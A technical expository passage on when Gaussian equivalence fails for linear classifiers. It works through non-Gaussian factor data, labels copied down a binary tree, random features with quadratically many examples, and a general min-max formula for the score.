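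The difference can be large. Suppose there is one informative factor, with $s=\sqrt2$ and $e=\pm1$ with equal probability. Positive examples then have $z=2.41$ or $z=0.41$, and negative examples have $z=-2.41$ or $z=-0.41$, so classifying by the sign of $z$ makes no mistakes. The matched Gaussian mixture is the same as the worked example up to scale, so its lowest possible error is 7.9%.

Now suppose the classifier has to learn the direction, using the square loss and a vanishing penalty. At every $\alpha>1$, the equations give $m=0.67$, $\psi=0.47$ and a noise variance of $\sigma^2=1/(3(\alpha-1))$. The score of a new positive example is Gaussian, with mean either 1.14 or 0.20 and variance $\sigma^2$.

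| $\alpha$ | Test error, matched Gaussian | Test error, two-valued factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 8.2% | 0.4% |

With little data, noise in the weights hides the gap between the classes, and the Gaussian prediction of the test error is only slightly too low. With plenty of data, the gap becomes visible and the prediction is about twenty times too high. The two test errors cross between $\alpha=5$ and $\alpha=10$, so a match at a single sample ratio would not show that the informative factor is Gaussian.

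### Why the square loss stops being optimal

The values of $m$, $\psi$ and $\sigma$ in that example are the same for both columns. For the square loss, $f$ is a linear function of the label and the score, so averages such as $\mathbb E[z_kf]$ and $\mathbb E[f^2]$ involve only means and variances. Mai and Liao prove that, with this loss, training on factor data or on the matched Gaussian mixture gives weights with the same distribution. The two classifiers therefore make the same proportion of mistakes on any common test set. The predicted test error can still be wrong, because the Gaussian theory tests the weights on Gaussian data instead of factor data.

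It also means the square loss cannot take advantage of a non-Gaussian factor. Suppose there are two informative factors. One has $s_1=1.5$ and noise $e_1=\pm1$, so its sign gives the label perfectly. The other has $s_2=0.5$ and Gaussian noise. With unlimited data, the square loss still weights the factors in the ratio 3 to 1, as it would for Gaussian data. In half of the examples, the first factor has the correct sign but a magnitude of only 0.5, and noise in the second factor causes some of these to be misclassified. The resulting error is 1.1%, although ignoring the second factor would give zero. The logistic loss keeps falling as the weight on the first factor grows, so minimizing it without a penalty drives the error to zero.

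Mai and Liao compared the logistic and square losses on data of this kind, with 800 examples and 200 features. The logistic loss was more accurate than the square loss at its best ridge penalty, but it had no such advantage on the matched Gaussian mixture. The Gaussian result agrees with earlier theorems that the square loss is optimal for Gaussian mixtures in the proportional limit, both without a penalty and with a well-chosen ridge penalty. It is not yet known which loss is best for non-Gaussian factors, and the answer may depend on the sample ratio.

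The theorem requires a smooth loss, which excludes the hinge loss. The classes must have opposite means and the same covariance, and the informative directions must be orthogonal to the noise directions. The theorem's condition, unlike that of the class-by-class theorem of Dandi and colleagues, concerns only the data, so one can check it before training.

### Labels copied down a tree

Factor data have a fixed number of informative directions among many independent ones, whereas in hierarchical data a few hidden variables influence every feature at once. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello, 2026) studies the simplest case. A label $y=\pm1$ sits at the root of a binary tree. Each node passes its value to two children, and each child flips the value with probability $\varepsilon$. The $d=2^L$ leaves after $L$ generations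 are the features from which a linear classifier must recover $y$.

By symmetry, a classifier trained on unlimited data gives every leaf the same weight, so it takes a majority vote. Let $p=1-2\varepsilon$, the correlation between parent and child. The sum of the leaves has mean $y(2p)^L$. Dividing the sum by this mean gives the normalised vote $c$, which has mean 1 and, on a deep tree, variance

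$$\gamma=\frac{1-p^2}{2p^2-1}.$$

The variance is finite when $2p^2>1$, that is, for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.146. Above this threshold, no method can recover the root of an infinitely deep tree better than chance.

At $\varepsilon=0.02$, $p=0.96$ and $\gamma=0.0784/0.8432=0.093$. A Gaussian vote with this mean and variance would be wrong with probability

$$\Phi\Big(-\frac1{\sqrt{0.093}}\Big)=\Phi(-3.28)\approx0.05\%.$$

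The true error follows from what happens at the root. With probability $2\times0.02\times0.98=3.92\%$, exactly one of its two children flips. The halves of the tree then carry opposite labels with equal strength, and the vote is a coin toss, which contributes 1.96%. With probability 0.04% both children flip, and the vote is almost always wrong. If neither flips, the vote is wrong with some small probability $a$. Altogether, the error is

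$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,a\;\ge\;\varepsilon.$$

The majority vote is therefore wrong at least 2% of the time, about forty times as often as the Gaussian formula predicts. Adding leaves cannot remove this error because one flip at the top changes half of them. The ratio of the true error to the Gaussian prediction grows as the noise falls, since the prediction shrinks roughly like $e^{-1/(8\varepsilon)}$ and the true error only like $\varepsilon$. Near the threshold, the vote becomes almost Gaussian and the two error rates agree.

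Garnier-Brun and colleagues repair the theory by splitting the score into the vote and everything else. All the directions at right angles to the vote are uncorrelated with it, so they write

$$y\,\omega=m\,c+\sqrt Q\,\xi$$

for a fresh example, with the exact distribution of $c$ and an independent standard Gaussian $\xi$. To sample $c$, they use the fact that a tree consists of two smaller trees:

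$$c\;\overset{d}{=}\;\frac{\eta_1c_1+\eta_2c_2}{2p},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent copies of $c$, each $\eta_i$ is $-1$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and $+1$ otherwise, and the equality is between distributions. They start with a large pool of ones and repeatedly replace its members using this rule.

The equations for $V$, $Q$ and their conjugates keep the single-cloud form, with the spectrum of the remaining directions. The equation for $m$ becomes

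$$\lambda\,(2p^2)^{-L}\,m=\alpha\,\mathbb E[c\,f],$$

where $f$ is the pull for the label $+1$. This is again a balance between the penalty and the average pull, as in the factor model. The factor $(2p^2)^{-L}$ appears because the signal along the vote grows with depth, so the penalty hardly restrains it. The test error is $\mathbb E_c[\Phi(-mc/\sqrt Q)]$.

Finite depth matters because even a tree with many leaves has few generations. After $L$ generations, the variance of the vote differs from its infinite-depth limit by a fraction $(2p^2)^{-L}$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, this fraction is 8% for a tree with 1,024 leaves, which has ten generations. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore solve the equations at the actual depth. Their results closely matched logistic regression on simulated trees with 64 to 16,384 leaves, on both sides of the threshold.

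They have not proved that the remaining directions act like independent Gaussian noise, and this is clearly false for one of them. The difference between the two halves of the tree is uncorrelated with the vote, but it is large exactly when the halves disagree and the vote is close to zero. But in the proportional limit, this direction contributes only a share of order $1/d$ to $Q$.

### Double descent in two stages

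In the tree model, the test error starts to fall long before the number of examples is comparable to the number of features. Consider the simplest estimate of the weights, the average of $yx$ over the training set. Its signal along the vote adds up across examples, and on a deep tree this signal is large. The estimate beats chance clearly once $n$ reaches about

$$n_\star=\frac{B\,d}{(2p^2)^{2L}}\;\propto\;d^{\,1-2\log_2(2p^2)},$$

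where $B$ is the average squared variance of the other directions. For $\varepsilon$ between about 0.080 and 0.146, $B$ stays finite and the exponent lies between 0 and 1. At $\varepsilon=0.12$ the exponent is 0.58. With $d=2^{20}$, or about a million leaves, $n_\star$ is roughly 6,500.

Convex losses with a fixed ridge penalty give the same result to leading order, because the loss and the penalty cancel from the signal-to-noise ratio. On a very deep tree, the learning curve therefore has two separate stages. Around $n_\star$, the test error falls from 50% to the error of the majority vote and stays there. When $n$ becomes comparable to $d$, a classifier with a weak penalty starts to fit the noise in the other directions, and the error rises to a peak, then falls back to the majority-vote error as $n$ grows further. A stronger penalty flattens the peak but does not move the early descent.

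Simulations with up to 65,536 leaves show both descents and the peak, but the error never settles at the majority-vote level between them. The two stages move apart only slowly as the tree gets deeper. Below $\varepsilon\approx0.080$, even a single training example gives a better-than-chance classifier at any depth. The formulas for the early descent don't apply in this range because results vary too much from one small training set to another.

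### Random features with quadratically many examples

Gaussian equivalence can fail even when the raw inputs are Gaussian. The proofs for random features assume that the number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow in proportion to the input dimension $D$. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) let both grow in proportion to $D^2$. A classifier then has enough data to learn the $D(D+1)/2$ products of pairs of input coordinates, including squares.

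They explain the failure with a simpler feature map that lists all these products directly: $(a_i^2-1)/\sqrt2$ for each input and $a_ia_j$ for each pair. The weights form a symmetric matrix $B$, and the score is

$$\frac{a^\top Ba-\operatorname{tr}B}{\sqrt2}=\sum_ib_i\,\frac{g_i^2-1}{\sqrt2},$$

where the $b_i$ are the eigenvalues of $B$ and the $g_i$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. If many small eigenvalues contribute, the central limit theorem makes the score nearly Gaussian. If one eigenvalue dominates, the score has the skewed shape of a squared Gaussian.

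The target decides which case applies. Ridge regression learns a multiple of the target's own matrix plus a remainder whose eigenvalues are all small. A target with random coefficients on all the products has no dominant eigenvalue, and Gaussian equivalence holds. A target that depends on a single projection, such as $((u\cdot a)^2-1)/\sqrt2$ with $|u|=1$, has exactly one non-zero eigenvalue. The score is then

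$$t\,\frac{g^2-1}{\sqrt2}+\text{Gaussian noise},\qquad g=u\cdot a,$$

for some number $t$. Both the target and the score contain the same non-Gaussian term.

The matched Gaussian still gives the right squared error, but the wrong rate of sign errors. This target is positive for 31.7% of inputs, whereas a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would be positive for half. If the score and the target have a correlation of 0.9, their signs differ on about 16.3% of inputs, while the Gaussian formula $\arccos(0.9)/\pi$ gives 14.4%.

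Wen and colleagues tested actual random features with 50 inputs and 1,250 examples. They used two targets, a polynomial in a single projection and one with random coefficients, for which Gaussian equivalence makes the same predictions. These predictions were right for the random-coefficient target under every combination of squared or hinge training loss with squared or sign test error, but for the single-projection target only when training and testing both used squared error.

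The repair keeps the projection $u\cdot a$ exact. For the simplified feature map, the replacement features are

$$\frac{g^2-1}{\sqrt2}\,\theta+(I-\theta\theta^\top)\,G,$$

where $\theta$ is the unit vector of the target's coefficients and $G$ is a Gaussian vector independent of $g$. This is a Gaussian model with one non-Gaussian direction. Wen and colleagues proved that a model of this kind gives the correct training and test errors for random features, for a large class of losses and targets. Their proof replaces the real examples one at a time, as Hu and Lu's does, but in two rounds.

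MNIST images have 784 pixels, so $D^2$ is about 615,000, far more than the 70,000 images available. But the pixels are strongly correlated. If only 50 directions carried most of the variation, the quadratic regime would begin at a few thousand examples, well within the range of the experiments on real images.

### A formula for the score

The factor and tree models each come with a known special direction. Yaakoubi and colleagues give a formula that finds this direction for general data. In symbols, their two-part prediction for the score of a fresh example is

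$$\bar w\cdot x+\sigma\xi,$$

where $\bar w$ is again the average of the trained weights and $\xi$ is a standard Gaussian variable independent of $x$. The first term is the informative projection. The score is Gaussian exactly when this projection is.

To find $\bar w$ and $\sigma$, they solve a min-max problem. With the loss averaged over examples and the factor $\sqrt d$ absorbed into the weights, it is

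$$\min_{\bar w,\sigma,V}\;\max_{\beta,\nu}\;\Big\{\mathbb E\big[M_V(\bar w\cdot x+\sigma\xi)\big]+r(\bar w)+\frac{\beta^2V}2-\frac{\nu\sigma^2}2-\frac{\beta^2}{2n}\operatorname{tr}\big[C(\nu C+H)^{-1}\big]\Big\}.$$

$M_V$ is the Moreau envelope of the loss, $C$ is the covariance of the features, $r$ is the penalty including its strength, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $r$ at zero. The first average uses the true joint distribution of features and labels. The fluctuations of the weights enter only through $C$, as they would for Gaussian data. Setting the derivative with respect to $\bar w$ to zero gives

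$$\nabla r(\bar w)=\mathbb E[x\,f],$$

which is the balance between penalty and average pull that determines the weights in the factor and tree models.

The problem involves a whole vector $\bar w$, so in general it does not reduce to a few scalar equations. It does reduce when the features are the sum of a signal confined to a few directions and independent Gaussian noise. Yaakoubi and colleagues show that $\bar w$ then lies in the span of the signal directions multiplied by $(H+\nu C_N)^{-1}$, where $C_N$ is the noise covariance. This space has no more dimensions than the signal.

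The min-max problem relies on their unproved conjecture that Gordon's comparison extends to non-Gaussian data. The score formula also assumes that the trained weights behave like a Gaussian vector. They support it with simulations and their MNIST test of threes and sixes against fours and sevens.

The formula does not cover the heavy-tailed clouds. It assumes that any function of an example that changes slowly with the features has a bounded variance. The length $|x|$ changes slowly, but a point with random variance $\Delta$ has length about $\sqrt{d\Delta}$, so the variance of the length grows in proportion to $d$. The noise term also has the wrong form for these data, since it should be wider for examples with a large $\Delta$.

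### What each model keeps exact

All these repairs use conditional Gaussian equivalence but differ in what they keep exact. The table also shows whether a Gaussian with matching means and covariances correctly predicts the squared error of a classifier trained with the square loss.

| Data | Kept exact | Squared error from matched Gaussian | Support for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variances | Each point's variance | Wrong | Replica calculation, simulations |
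| Independent factors | The informative factors | Right | Proof |
| Tree | The majority vote | Right, if the other directions are Gaussian | Approximation, simulations |
| Quadratic random features | The target's few projections | Right | Proof |
| General formula | The projection on the average weights | Right | Conjecture, simulations |

Unlike the other models, random variances affect the length of an example rather than its position along a special direction. In the other models, fluctuations of the weights add nearly the same amount of noise to every score, and the results for the square loss depend only on second moments of what remains. With random variances, both the noise and the sensitivity change from one example to the next, so even the square loss gives different results, and treating more directions exactly would not help.

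The models also differ in how one finds the variables to keep. In the tree model, symmetry identifies the majority vote before any training. In the factor and random-feature models, the special directions are the ones on which the label depends, and the theorist knows them from constructing the data. For real images, these directions are unknown, and the average weights in the general formula depend on the loss and the penalty as well as the data. One can estimate these average weights by training on many separate samples and averaging the results.
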